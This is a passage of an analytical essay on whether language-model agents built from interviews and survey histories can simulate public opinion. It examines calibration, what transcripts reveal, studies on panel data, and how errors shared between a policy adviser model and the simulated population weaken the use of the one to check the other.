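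The Twin-2K-500 agents were not useful substitutes in the 12 experiments, but these results don't show how interview agents would do on attitudes. For General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between people and agents that had both interviews and survey answers. This is the correlation between the attitudes assumed to lie behind the answers, which is usually higher than the correlation between the answers themselves. If agents did as well on a policy question, combining their answers with 400 human answers could give an estimate as precise as one from up to about 680 human answers alone. The researchers could then survey fewer people, but they would still need some human answers to find out whether the correlation held.

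### A simulated average worth about ten people

Calibration combines agents' answers with human answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* offers a way to judge how accurate the agents' average is on its own. Across the study's 164 outcomes, the agents' average answer differed from the people's by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations, and 105 of the differences were statistically significant. Peng and colleagues estimate in a footnote that an average with this much error is about as accurate as the average from a random sample of ten people.

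The estimate compares squared errors. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error equal to the variance of individual answers divided by n, so for ten people it is 0.1 of the variance. The agents' typical gap is 0.352, which squared is about 0.12. Setting the two errors equal gives about eight people, which the researchers round to ten.

Eight is slightly too high, because squaring an average gap understates the average squared gap, in which large misses count for more. Comparing average gaps directly avoids this problem and shows that a random sample of about five people would typically miss by the same 0.352 standard deviations.

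The agents that Park and colleagues built from interviews and survey answers have a gap of 0.16 standard deviations. By the researchers' own method, that makes their average about as informative as answers from 39 people, compared with about ten for demographic agents. The direct comparison gives about 25 and seven. Anchoring agents in data from real people can therefore make the simulated average several times as informative but still leave it less informative than a small survey.

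A human sample's error also shrinks as the sample grows, and is typically about 0.05 standard deviations with 400 people. Adding agents would not remove the systematic part of their gap. A researcher also can't assume that the next simulated average will be worth ten people, or 39, because each figure is an average over questions that people have already answered. Applying either figure to a new question is itself a form of heuristic validation.

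### When no human outcome exists

The demand for fresh human answers is hardest to meet where an outside check would be most useful. For example, researchers can't observe whether drivers would give up their cars under a road charge that no government has introduced. They can ask drivers what they would do and calibrate the agents on the replies, but this corrects only the agents' errors about what people say. If 40 per cent of drivers say they would give up their cars and 15 per cent eventually do, agents that match the survey perfectly will still overestimate the share by 25 percentage points.

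Researchers might instead measure the agents' error in a city that already has a road charge and apply the same correction elsewhere. This works only if the error is similar in both places. Wang and colleagues had this problem when they applied corrections learned from the partisan study's participants to agents of the Twin-2K-500 participants. The second group had never answered the partisan study's questions, so the researchers could not tell whether the corrected figures were accurate for them.

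Taken strictly, the calibration view allows firm conclusions about how people say they would react to an untried policy, but none about its effects. Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that governments have to decide anyway, and that an imperfect forecast may be better than none. Park and colleagues suggest that simulations might be used, among other things, to anticipate the effects of sudden shocks before any real data exist. Hullman and colleagues would accept such a forecast only as a hypothesis.

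### Using agents to explore and to design studies

Both sides agree that agents can help before a human study begins. Researchers can try many versions of a question or a policy on agents, drop the ones that look unpromising and test the rest on people. They can also use agents to find confusing instructions or to decide which published findings most need repeating. Mistakes at this stage waste effort, but the conclusions are still based on people's answers.

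Anchoring may help with this. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, agents with interviews and survey answers overstated the effects but largely put them in the right order, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and human effect sizes. In one experiment where people showed almost no effect, demographic agents and agents with only survey answers produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions, while agents with interviews produced no significant effect. These results are encouraging, but five experiments are limited evidence.

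Evidence from larger collections of studies is less favourable. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 published studies in which language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of effects that were not significant in people. Suppose a researcher uses the models to screen 100 ideas, ten of which would work. At those rates, the models would produce significant results for about eight of the ten good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones, which is no better than choosing at random.

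Exaggerated effects also mislead researchers who use agents to decide how many people to recruit. Park and colleagues found that agents given interviews and survey answers overstated effects by a median factor of 4.9, and they warn that studies planned from such simulations will recruit too few participants. The shortfall can be severe because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the assumed effect. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with the usual 80 per cent chance of success takes about 390 people in each group. If the agents suggest an effect of 0.98, researchers will plan for about 17.

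If there are 50 predictions to check and only enough money to ask people about ten, some of the ten should be chosen at random from those on which the agents and the adviser agree. Checking the predictions on which they disagree most is a good way to find errors that only one of them makes, but errors they share will be among the predictions on which they agree.

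## How much of an agent's answer comes from the person

Calibration against fresh human answers corrects agents' errors whatever their source. Without those answers, it matters a great deal whether an agent's answer comes from the person or from the base model. If a participant has already told the interviewer the answer to a survey question, the agent only has to find the remark, and its answer depends little on the base model's training text. When the transcript doesn't settle the question, the base model must supply most of the answer, and an adviser trained on similar text may well give the same one. Defenders of interviews and sceptics first disagree about how much of a person's answers personal data can determine.

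### Answers that a transcript contains, implies or lacks

Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the full transcripts of 200 of their participants. For each of the 150 scored survey questions, it judged whether the transcript contained the person's answer, implied it with reasonable confidence, or did neither. It had to cite the passage when it found an answer or a basis for one.

On average, the transcripts stated the answers to 10.5 per cent of a person's questions, and either stated or implied the answers to 41.4 per cent. For one person, that is about 16 answers stated in the interview, 46 implied, and 88 neither stated nor implied. The model also judged the personality statements and the economic games.

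| Type of question | Transcript contains the answer | Transcript contains or implies the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 survey questions | 10.5% | 41.4% |
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |
| Personality statements | 2.6% | 53% |
| Economic games | 0% | 5.5% |

The interviews cover what people have done and how they see themselves much better than what they think about public issues. For 67 of the 150 survey questions, none of the 200 transcripts contained the answer. Support for a road charge or a new tax is an attitude, so an agent asked about it would nearly always have to infer the answer, and would have no clear basis for the inference about three times in four. An interview about transport would presumably do better on road charges. But if the adviser's next proposal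 could be about anything, someone would have to rely on a general interview like the one the sociologists scripted.

Interview agents tended to have a larger lead over survey agents on questions where a larger share of participants' transcripts contained the answer. Across the 150 questions, the correlation was 0.51.

### What an inference borrows from the base model

Some of the implied answers follow almost by logic. One participant said, "I've been on disability for about 17 years", so they almost certainly have no supervisor at work. Other answers are inferred from a related opinion. A woman who listed gun legislation among her issues, and called guns that can kill many people "weapons of war", probably favours requiring a permit to buy a gun. The loosest inferences rely on a general label. One person described themselves as "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", and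 the model inferred their view of the death penalty from that.

These inferences depend on the training text to very different degrees. Inferring that a person without a job has no boss requires no knowledge of public opinion. But the step from "progressive" to opposing executions relies on a pattern in American opinion, which the base model learned from its training text and an adviser probably learned too. Both would be wrong about a progressive who supports the death penalty. The remark also adds little to what is in a demographic agent's prompt, which already gives the person's ideology. So the 31 per cent of answers that the transcripts only imply are at best partly independent of the training text, and some are hardly independent at all.

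The labels have a related weakness, because Opus 5.5 both assigned them and served as the agents' base model. If it overestimates how closely views on the death penalty follow ideology, it will label an answer on that topic as implied and then, as an agent, predict it wrongly. Human readers might accept fewer of the inferences. The 10.5 per cent figure is more reliable, since it includes only answers contained in a passage.

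The same procedure also measured what survey agents can draw on, which is a participant's other survey and personality answers. These contained 5.5 per cent of the answers the agents had to predict, and contained or implied 54.8 per cent. Survey agents therefore have fewer answers to look up than interview agents and many more to infer, yet the two types are equally accurate overall. This suggests that an implied answer helps an agent much less than a stated one.

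### The lead on questions that the interview leaves open

Interview agents still beat demographic agents by about five percentage points on questions that the labelling model classed as neither answered nor clearly implied by the transcripts. Over 88 questions, that is four or five extra correct answers per person. The interview agents' total lead is 13 or 14 answers, so roughly a third of the benefit of an interview comes from these questions.

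An older analysis supports the same conclusion. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from OpenAI, label the transcripts of 59 participants, then dropped questions from the scoring, starting with those the transcripts most often answered. After they dropped 80 questions, the interview agents still had a normalised accuracy of 0.79, against 0.71 for demographic agents. In a further test, they dropped the 30 questions whose answers were easiest to look up, and the interview agents led by 0.095. Also dropping the 30 whose answers were easiest to infer reduced the lead only to 0.080.

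Park and colleagues say they have not yet identified what else contributes. Perhaps the labels miss weak hints. A single remark about a neighbour or a hospital bill may not justify a confident inference about the person's view of welfare spending, but a dozen together might. In that case, the agent's answer would still come from what the person said.

A less welcome possibility is that the interview gives the base model a more precise type to work from. An interview adds schooling, income, faith, work, health and upbringing to the five attributes of a demographic agent, and the model may predict the answers of churchgoing union members from small towns better than those of white conservatives of 50. The interview would then identify the type, but the answer would come from the training text. This matters to someone checking an adviser, because the agent's answer could still be a stereotype,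 though about a narrower group, and the adviser may have learned the same one.

When interview agents and demographic agents gave different answers, the interview agents matched the person 59 per cent of the time and the demographic agents only about a quarter of the time. So the interviews capture many of the ways people differ from what their demographics would predict. Overall, though, interview agents agreed slightly more often with the demographic agents (72 per cent) than with the people they represented (69 per cent). Only the agents that also had survey answers agreed more often with the people than with the demographic agents.

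One can also count the answers that personal data changed. When the researchers ran the model 200 times with no information about the person, an average of 98 per cent of the runs gave the same answer to a question, so departures from this default answer are unlikely to be chance. Agents with both interviews and survey answers gave the default 64 times in 100. Of the other 36 answers, about 24 matched the person's, while the default would have matched at most nine. About a third of these agents' 73 correct answers in every 100 therefore differed from the default. The interviews and survey answers may have confirmed some of the other 49, but the model would have got those right without them. In the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, by contrast, much of the movement away from the default brought agents no closer to the people they represented.

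The transcript is also of little use without a model that can interpret it well. Park and colleagues converted each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained decision trees to predict survey answers from it. The trees scored 61.6 per cent, no better than trees that had only the five demographic attributes, and 7.8 points below the interview agents. The comparison wasn't fair, because averaging a two-hour conversation into 128 numbers must lose most of its details. Still, what the agents gain from an interview depends on the base model's ability to connect a remark with a question, and no test so far separates this ability from the model's assumptions about people.

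### What remains after most of the transcript is gone

With a random 80 per cent of the transcript deleted, leaving about 1,300 of the person's words, agents kept three-quarters of their lead over demographic agents on the survey, and their personality correlation fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. If agents mainly looked up answers, they should have done much worse, because a fact mentioned once would survive the deletion only about one time in five.

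Most of the lead must therefore come from things that run through the whole conversation, such as a person's politics, faith, money troubles or health. Park and colleagues suggest that once a model has information relevant to a topic, further details hardly change its predictions. A cheaper 25-minute interview might therefore do nearly as well as a two-hour one, although a random fifth of a long interview covers more subjects than its first 25 minutes would.

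Deleting four-fifths of the interview lowered accuracy only slightly, which doesn't clearly support the claim that agents capture individuals. People's outlooks may be coherent enough for a fifth of an interview to reveal most of what matters. Alternatively, a fifth may be enough to identify the person's type, and the base model supplies the rest of the answer. Switching to bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy by less than a point, but neither test can distinguish between these explanations because both predict small losses.

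### Longer survey histories

Other researchers have varied the amount of personal data directly, using long-running surveys not designed for building agents. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used LISS, a panel of randomly selected Dutch households. They built agents for 500 people from data collected before 2023 and scored them against the same people's later answers. In one of their two tasks, the agents used answers from one-off surveys on particular topics to predict later answers to the panel's regular questionnaires, which covered other subjects such as health, work and politics.

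The table shows the results with GPT-5.4 as the base model. The last column measures how far the agents' distribution of answers was from the people's, where 0 means the two were identical.

| What the agent receives | Exact matches | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background attributes | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Attributes and a written profile of past answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
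| The same, plus the past answers closest in meaning to the question | 53.1% | 0.306 |

All the personal data added 5.3 points to individual accuracy, and the background attributes accounted for more than half of that. Years of survey answers added 2.4 points. The distributions improved more, again mostly because of the background attributes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly worse, but both showed the same pattern.

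Jia and colleagues also found that the agents did best on questions that nearly everyone answers alike and on people with common patterns of answers. The agents did worst on people with rare patterns. A base model is least able to guess these people's answers, so personal data should matter most for them. When the researchers clustered similar people together and did the same with the agents, the two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common. These results support the sceptics, though the agents' prompts included only a summary and a selection of answers, never the complete history.

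In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got better results using the German Socio-Economic Panel, whose 2023 wave contains more than 900 answers per person. They built agents for 500 people and scored them on 183 held-out questions. To see how much history the agents needed, they ranked the available questions by how evenly people's answers were spread over the options, then tested five increasing amounts of history with each of three open-weight models.

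Accuracy and the correlation across people rose with every addition to the prompt, but the gains shrank once it contained three-quarters of the ranked questions. Accuracy reached 78.8 per cent, with partial credit for near misses, and the correlation reached 0.590. That correlation is three times the average in the mega-study, whose agents also had hundreds of answers each.

The most likely reason is that in the German study the history and the held-out questions came from the same panel, which covers topics such as employment, income and family. An answer about a person's job narrows down the likely answers to several other questions. In the Dutch task the history and the questions came from separate questionnaires, and in the mega-study the researchers wrote new questions on unrelated subjects. A long history seems to help when it contains answers to closely related questions. Neither panel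 was designed for building agents, so the German result also shows that agents don't need a purpose-built interview.

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, studied people's views on saving for retirement, a topic closer to policy. Most of the researchers work for AXA, an insurer that also helped fund the Stanford study, and two of the Stanford researchers took part. The team used a European survey of people over 50 to build agents for respondents in France, Germany and Spain. Demographic agents received seven attributes, including income, education and marital status. Survey agents received about 175 answers on health, work, money and social life, including the same seven attributes.

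Each agent then answered five questions about planning ahead, financial risk and financial knowledge. The demographic agents' answers clustered around the average and showed too much financial knowledge, with more correct answers and fewer "don't know" replies than real people gave. The survey agents had both faults to a lesser degree. A government that consulted the demographic agents about a pension reform would be consulting a simulated public that understands interest rates better than the real one does. An adviser might easily assume that the real public understands them that well too.

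The researchers also tried to reproduce an American study of retirement saving, using agents built from the 2004 General Social Survey. That study had found that thinking about the future, tolerating financial risk and knowing about retirement planning each predict how much people save. It had also found interactions, meaning that the effect of one trait depends on another. For instance, financial knowledge might make more difference to people who think far ahead. Both types of agent reproduced the separate effects, but only the survey agents produced significant interactions, and these sometimes differed from the human ones in size and direction. Common sense would suggest the separate effects, so a base model can produce them without information about particular people. The interactions are harder to guess, and the personal answers seem to have contributed something to them that the demographic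 attributes could not.

### Rearranging a history and adding inferences to it

The mega-study's agents may have done poorly because they had the right information in a form they couldn't use. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) tested this in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, using 100 of the Twin-2K-500 participants. A language model rewrote each person's survey record as a three-part profile of their background and beliefs, how they make decisions, and what they value, including their budget, their attitude to risk and the prices they had said they would pay. Replacing the raw record in the prompt with these profiles raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points on one small OpenAI model and by 1.19 on another.

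The researchers then varied how freely the rewriting model could interpret the record. The strictest version allowed only what the person had stated, while looser versions also allowed inferences from demographics or from several answers taken together. Adding these inferences did not significantly improve results with either model. This fits the idea that a base model's inferences aren't new evidence about a person, although the agents could also have drawn the same inferences when answering.

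Most of the improvement came from the part about values. Adding it to the other two parts raised overall accuracy by 1.44 and 1.22 points, and raised accuracy by 3.40 and 2.60 points on questions about whether the person would buy a product at a given price. This is again a matter of relevance, since a description of what someone will pay helps to predict what they will buy. The part about decision-making added nothing significant to overall accuracy. The overall gains also depend on the scoring, because the buying questions make up a third of the scored items. When Ye and colleagues gave each of the 17 tasks equal weight, only one of the two improvements over the raw record remained significant.

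By contrast, Kinzinger and Hartmann found that, with the full history, all three of their models were more accurate when prompted with the raw questions and answers than with a narrative summary. The two studies used different models, data and summaries, so each result could hold in its own setting. But none of these ways of rearranging a person's history has made weak agents strong. In the Twin-2K-500 and Stanford data, format changed accuracy by about a point, while the interviews or survey answers in the Stanford study raised it nine to twelve points above what demographics alone could achieve.

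### Group figures without interviews

Someone checking a policy adviser usually needs totals for a population or a group, and may not need to model individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a language model trained on more than 12 million published results from about 40 countries, each showing how one group, such as women aged 25 to 34, answered one question. The training used no interviews or individual records. Given a country's overall result on a question, the model predicts how a particular group's result will differ.

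In a sample of recent opinion surveys, the new model correctly predicted the direction of 84.3 per cent of the group differences that were too large to be sampling noise. A conventional statistical model, which added each group's typical past difference to the national figure, got 76.8 per cent right. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scored about as well as the new model. On 278 held-out questions, an average of 4.5 per cent of the new model's predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real result, compared with 5.1 per cent for the statistical model and 5.6 per cent when the national figure was used for every group.

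Researchers can therefore predict group answers rather accurately without knowing any individual, at least on familiar surveys. Almost all of the 278 questions came from survey series that the model had seen in training. The Claude models were more accurate than the model on a separate set of new questions. Imam founded the company that sells the system and has released neither the model nor its training data, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The tests also didn't include agents built from interviews, which might do better on groups that statistical offices don't report on, such as night-shift workers who care for a parent.

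The small errors are also largely due to the national figure in the prompt. Real people had already answered the question, so the model only had to adjust their average. No such figure exists for a measure that nobody has been asked about. In Imam's trial on a planned metro closure, a standard transport formula estimated that 9.3 per cent of affected passengers would change their behaviour. The model predicted 11.8 per cent when given that estimate and 45 per cent when not. Without the estimate, its answers also hardly depended on how long the delays were.

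## Whether the errors that remain are the adviser's errors too

The evidence so far is consistent with a simulated population whose errors are smaller than its base model's but still in the same direction. It does not show that anchoring removes the errors the population shares with an adviser. Interviews and survey answers roughly halved the mean bias of Park and colleagues' agents, but halving a population's bias can leave its errors exactly as correlated with the adviser's as before. The calculation below shows why, using only the standard rules for variances and correlations. It is not taken from any of the studies described here.

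### Halving the bias without changing the correlation

On a given question, let b be the base model's error without any personal data, meaning its prediction minus the truth. Let k be the share of that error left after anchoring, and let u be any new error that the personal data introduce and that is unrelated to the adviser's. The population's error, s, is then

s = k·b + u

For example, suppose the base model overstates support for a road charge by 20 points. If the interviews remove half of that error but add a new one of −2 points, the agent population overstates support by 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 points.

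Now let a be the adviser's error on the same question. Over many questions, the covariance of a and s measures how far they rise and fall together, and it grows with the size of the errors. The correlation divides the covariance by the typical size of each error, which removes the effect of size. If k is the same for every question, and u is unrelated to b as well as to a, then

covariance of s and a = k × covariance of b and a

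variance of s = k² × variance of b + variance of u

correlation of s and a = correlation of b and a × k√(variance of b) ÷ √(k² × variance of b + variance of u)

When there is no new error, the top and bottom of the last fraction are equal and k drops out. Halving the bias then halves the covariance but does not change the correlation.

Suppose the base model's errors and the adviser's each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and anchoring leaves half of the base model's error. The table compares the base model alone with two anchored populations, one with no new error and one with new error of variance 0.25. The gap in the last two rows is the adviser's prediction minus the population's. Someone without human answers can see only this gap.

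| | No personal data | Anchored, no new error | Anchored, with new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the population's error | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Covariance with the adviser's error | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correlation with the adviser's error | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Average gap when the adviser is 10 points off | 2 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| Correlation between the gap and the adviser's error | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

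Anchoring without new error leaves the correlation at 0.8 but makes the check much better. A ten-point mistake by the adviser now produces a gap of six points instead of two, and the predictions with the largest gaps are mostly the ones the adviser got most wrong. New error makes the gap a worse guide to the adviser's mistakes, even though it lowers the error correlation to 0.57 and so makes the agents look more independent. A researcher who reported only the error correlation would therefore rank the worse of the two anchored populations higher. The size of the shared error matters more than the correlation, as does any constant bias, which none of these correlations would detect.

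### Why a thousand agents do not average the bias away

Each agent's error is partly its own and partly shared with the other agents, because they all run on the same base model. Averaging reduces only the first part. Suppose the base model's bias is typically 10 points on a question, anchoring halves it, and each agent also has a random error of about 32 points. Averaging over ten agents still leaves a random error of about 10 points, twice the remaining bias. If the base model's bias again has a correlation of 0.8 with the adviser's errors, the correlation between the population's errors and the adviser's is only 0.36. With a thousand agents, the random error falls to about 1 point and the correlation rises to 0.78.

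The larger population is far more accurate, but almost all of its remaining error comes from the base model. A test on a few agents could therefore make a population look independent of the adviser when the full population is not.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, observed this limit directly. In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question and the price combines their beliefs. The researchers filled such a market with copies of one small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and calculated how many independent forecasters the copies were worth:

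effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × correlation between their errors)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent copies. Adding more hardly changes this effective number, because it can never exceed one divided by the correlation. When the researchers went from 5 copies to 40, it stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. The market was right 66 to 70 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy.

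Those copies all answered the same factual question, while each agent in a simulated population answers for a different person, so a larger population does help somewhat by covering more kinds of people.

### When anchoring works on some questions and not on others

The share of the error left after anchoring can vary from question to question. Suppose anchoring removes all of the error on a random half of the questions and none of it on the other half. On average, half of the bias remains, and the correlation with the adviser falls from 0.8 to 0.57, as it did with new error. But the population is now a perfect check on the first half of the questions and no better than the bare base model on the second, and neither the average nor the correlation shows which half a new question belongs to.

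The economic games give a rough idea of how much the share can vary, because Park and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 play them with no information about the player. In the trust game, a player decides how much money to send to a stranger, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. In the public goods game, players contribute to a common pot. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. The last column is calculated from the published averages for agents with both interviews and survey answers.

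| Game | People | No-information agents | Demographic agents | Combined agents | Share of error left (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, share of money sent | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Public goods game, share contributed | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, share who cooperated | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

Personal data removed five-sixths of the base model's error in the prisoner's dilemma and only a ninth of it in the trust game. If an adviser running on Opus 5.5 expected people to act as its own default does, it would predict that everyone cooperates, and the combined agents would show that something was wrong. In the trust game, the adviser would predict that people send half their money, the agents would send 52 per cent of theirs, and the close agreement would hide an error of 16 to 18 points. (A model asked to forecast what people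 will do may give a different answer from the same model asked to play, so this is only an illustration.)

Three games are too few to establish a typical value, but the share varied widely among them, even though all three were in one study with the same people, transcripts and model.

Personal data can also overcorrect an error or make it larger. Park and colleagues combined three survey questions, on whether people are trustworthy, fair and helpful, into an index from −1 to 1, where a higher score means a kinder view of people. Participants averaged −0.16 and demographic agents −0.02, which is 0.14 too high. The error was twice as large for agents with survey answers, which averaged +0.12. Interview agents averaged −0.24, making them more suspicious than the participants, and combined agents averaged −0.05, which kept most of the demographic agents' error. If an adviser also took too kind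 a view of people, the survey agents would wrongly confirm it and the interview agents would usefully contradict it, although the two types are equally accurate about individuals on the survey as a whole.

Changing the base model can reverse the direction of an error. The version of Qwen3.5-27B that the researchers fine-tuned on other participants' data sent 90 per cent of its money in the trust game and contributed 90 per cent in the public goods game. Its errors were about as large as those of the combined agents on Opus 5.5, but in the opposite direction. If the adviser had run on Opus 5.5 and shared that model's stingier default, these fine-tuned agents would have disagreed with it sharply.

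### A choice between two policies

Whether a smaller shared error is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a city must choose between an algorithm and a panel of officials to screen applicants for public jobs. The algorithm is supported by 46 per cent of residents and the panel by 50 per cent, so the algorithm trails by 4 points. The adviser and the base model both overestimate support for the algorithm relative to the panel by 10 points, which is plausible given how readily the agents in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues accepted algorithms in hiring. The adviser therefore reports that the algorithm leads by 6 points.

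| Population's remaining error in the algorithm's favour | Algorithm's lead in the simulation | Choice it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | +6 | Algorithm |
| 5 points | +1 | Algorithm |
| 3 points | −1 | Panel |
| 0 points | −4 | Panel |

If the error is halved, the simulated population still favors the wrong choice. If it is cut to 3 points, the population favors the right one, though it still overrates the algorithm and shares all of its remaining error with the adviser. In general, reducing the error corrects the choice when the remaining bias is smaller than the true margin, which here means less than two-fifths of the original error. If the algorithm actually trailed by 12 points, neither system would have chosen it even with the original error.

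Bias matters only if it affects the comparison between the algorithm and the panel. If both systems overstated support for each option by the same amount, the comparison would stay the same, but a trust in technology that most people don't share would skew it towards the algorithm.

In practice, nobody knows the true margin, but someone might try to extrapolate it from the two estimates. The adviser's estimate puts the algorithm 6 points ahead and the population's puts it 1 point ahead, so they might reason that anchoring moved the estimate in the right direction but not far enough. If anchoring left exactly half of the error, the remaining error would equal the 5 points already removed, and the true margin would be 1 − 5 = −4, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on the share of the error left. With the prisoner's dilemma's share of 0.17, the same two estimates would imply a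 tie, and with the trust game's 0.89, they would imply that the algorithm trails by about 40 points. Finding the right share for the question requires human answers, which could be used to calibrate the estimate directly.

A more modest rule is to treat a comparison as undecided when the simulated lead is smaller than the plausible bias. The combined agents' typical survey error is about 8 points, so a simulated lead of one or two points would be almost no evidence of a real one.

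### How often different models make the same mistakes

The formula also needs the correlation between the adviser's errors and the base model's. Researchers have measured similar quantities for models on other tasks, but each study defines error overlap differently, so the figures below are not directly comparable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has the largest comparison, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent at random. There, sharing a developer raised that rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8.

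Buying the adviser and the agents from different companies is a sensible precaution, but the two may still make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

The paper also tests using one model to judge others by comparing their answers with its own. The judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own developer. The judge also underestimated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A simulated population that shares an adviser's errors would overestimate the adviser's accuracy, because it would mark those errors as correct.

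Predicting a public reaction is closer to forecasting than to a multiple-choice exam. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models come from three developers, yet the average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after Spiro dropped the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

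That figure overstates how much the models have in common. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every surprising outcome gives all three models a large error in the same direction. Two forecasters who independently chose probabilities near 50 per cent for every event would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even with no shared sources of information. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if those figures come from similar yes-or-no questions.

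All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. Policy advisers with the same bias would overestimate how many people would respond to a measure, and simulated people might confirm that estimate.

Spiro also infers that the models inherited human biases from their training text, because the forecasting community's average errors in five subject areas before ChatGPT's release correlated with the models' errors at 0.87. This evidence is only suggestive, since five subject areas are very few and the correlation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

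Begin and colleagues tested four small models from different developers on factual questions that offered one true and one false answer. Two copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, and two different models had 0.40. The researchers say the questions may have raised both figures because they came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The difference between the figures is therefore more informative than either one alone. Using a different base model removed a substantial part of the correlation but left more than half of it.

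None of these tests involved anchored agents. The closest was a trial by Begin and colleagues, who gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, so changing the prompt alone can evidently make those errors less correlated. But an invented role contains no information about a real person, and the researchers compared the copies with one another, not with a separate adviser.

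### Errors that depend on the base model

The adviser and the simulated population should be least likely to share errors that change when researchers switch base models. Park and colleagues ran their agents on both GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5, with somewhat different prompts, and compared the distortions.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of demographic agents' answers, relative to people's | 0.94 | 0.70 |
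| Spread of combined agents' answers, relative to people's | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| *Share of the demographic agents' distortion that interviews and survey answers removed:* | | |
| Mean bias | 30% | 50% |
| Distance between distributions | 25% | 49% |
| Excess correlation between questions | 64% | 60% |
| Variation along one dimension | 66% | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | 60% | 60% |
| *Interview agents only:* | | |
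| Typical overstatement of experimental effects | 3.3 times | 5.2 times |
| Same survey answer when asked twice | 79% | 96% |

How narrowly demographic agents' answers are spread depends on the model, and with GPT-4o, personal data even made the spread slightly narrower. How much the agents exaggerated experimental effects also varied. The revised study corrects a mistake in the 2024 version, whose analysis script had greatly inflated one experiment's effect sizes. The corrected correlation between effects in people and in GPT-4o's interview agents is 0.68, down from the 0.98 first reported. For interview agents on Opus 5.5, the correlation is 0.91.

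Overly strong correlations between answers look more like a fault that language models share. Interview agents' answers were correlated with one another about twice as strongly as people's answers were (2.3 times on GPT-4o and 2.0 times on Opus 5.5), and personal data removed a similar share of the excess on both models. An adviser built on a third model might well have the same fault.

Personal data removed more of the mean bias on the newer model, so the share of an error that remains after anchoring depends on the base model as well as the question. Personal data may remove more of the bias in better models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that the errors of more accurate models also overlap more. These trends work against each other, and no result here shows which is stronger.

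Two models may show a distortion of the same size, or be equally accurate, and still go wrong on different questions. On a subset of 50 participants, interview agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and on Opus 5.5 both matched about 70 per cent of people's answers, but that doesn't show whether they missed the same 30 per cent.

### Other ways for the adviser to influence the check

The adviser and the simulated population are most directly linked when both run on the same base model, as in the simulated tax system by Karten and colleagues. This may also happen by accident, if the adviser's company and the simulation company both pick whichever model leads the rankings that month. If personal data leave some of that model's defaults in place, the population shares them with the adviser. The result from Begin and colleagues suggests that switching to another developer's model is worthwhile,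 though the two companies should also rule out a common origin for their models.

Similar later training may make separate models more alike. Begin and colleagues examined preference tuning, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that raters liked better. They compared published versions of the same model from before and after this step. In Tulu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation between errors in repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The study measured this change within each model and did not test whether preference tuning also brings different developers' models closer together, but that seems likely where raters reward the same kind of cautious, agreeable answer.

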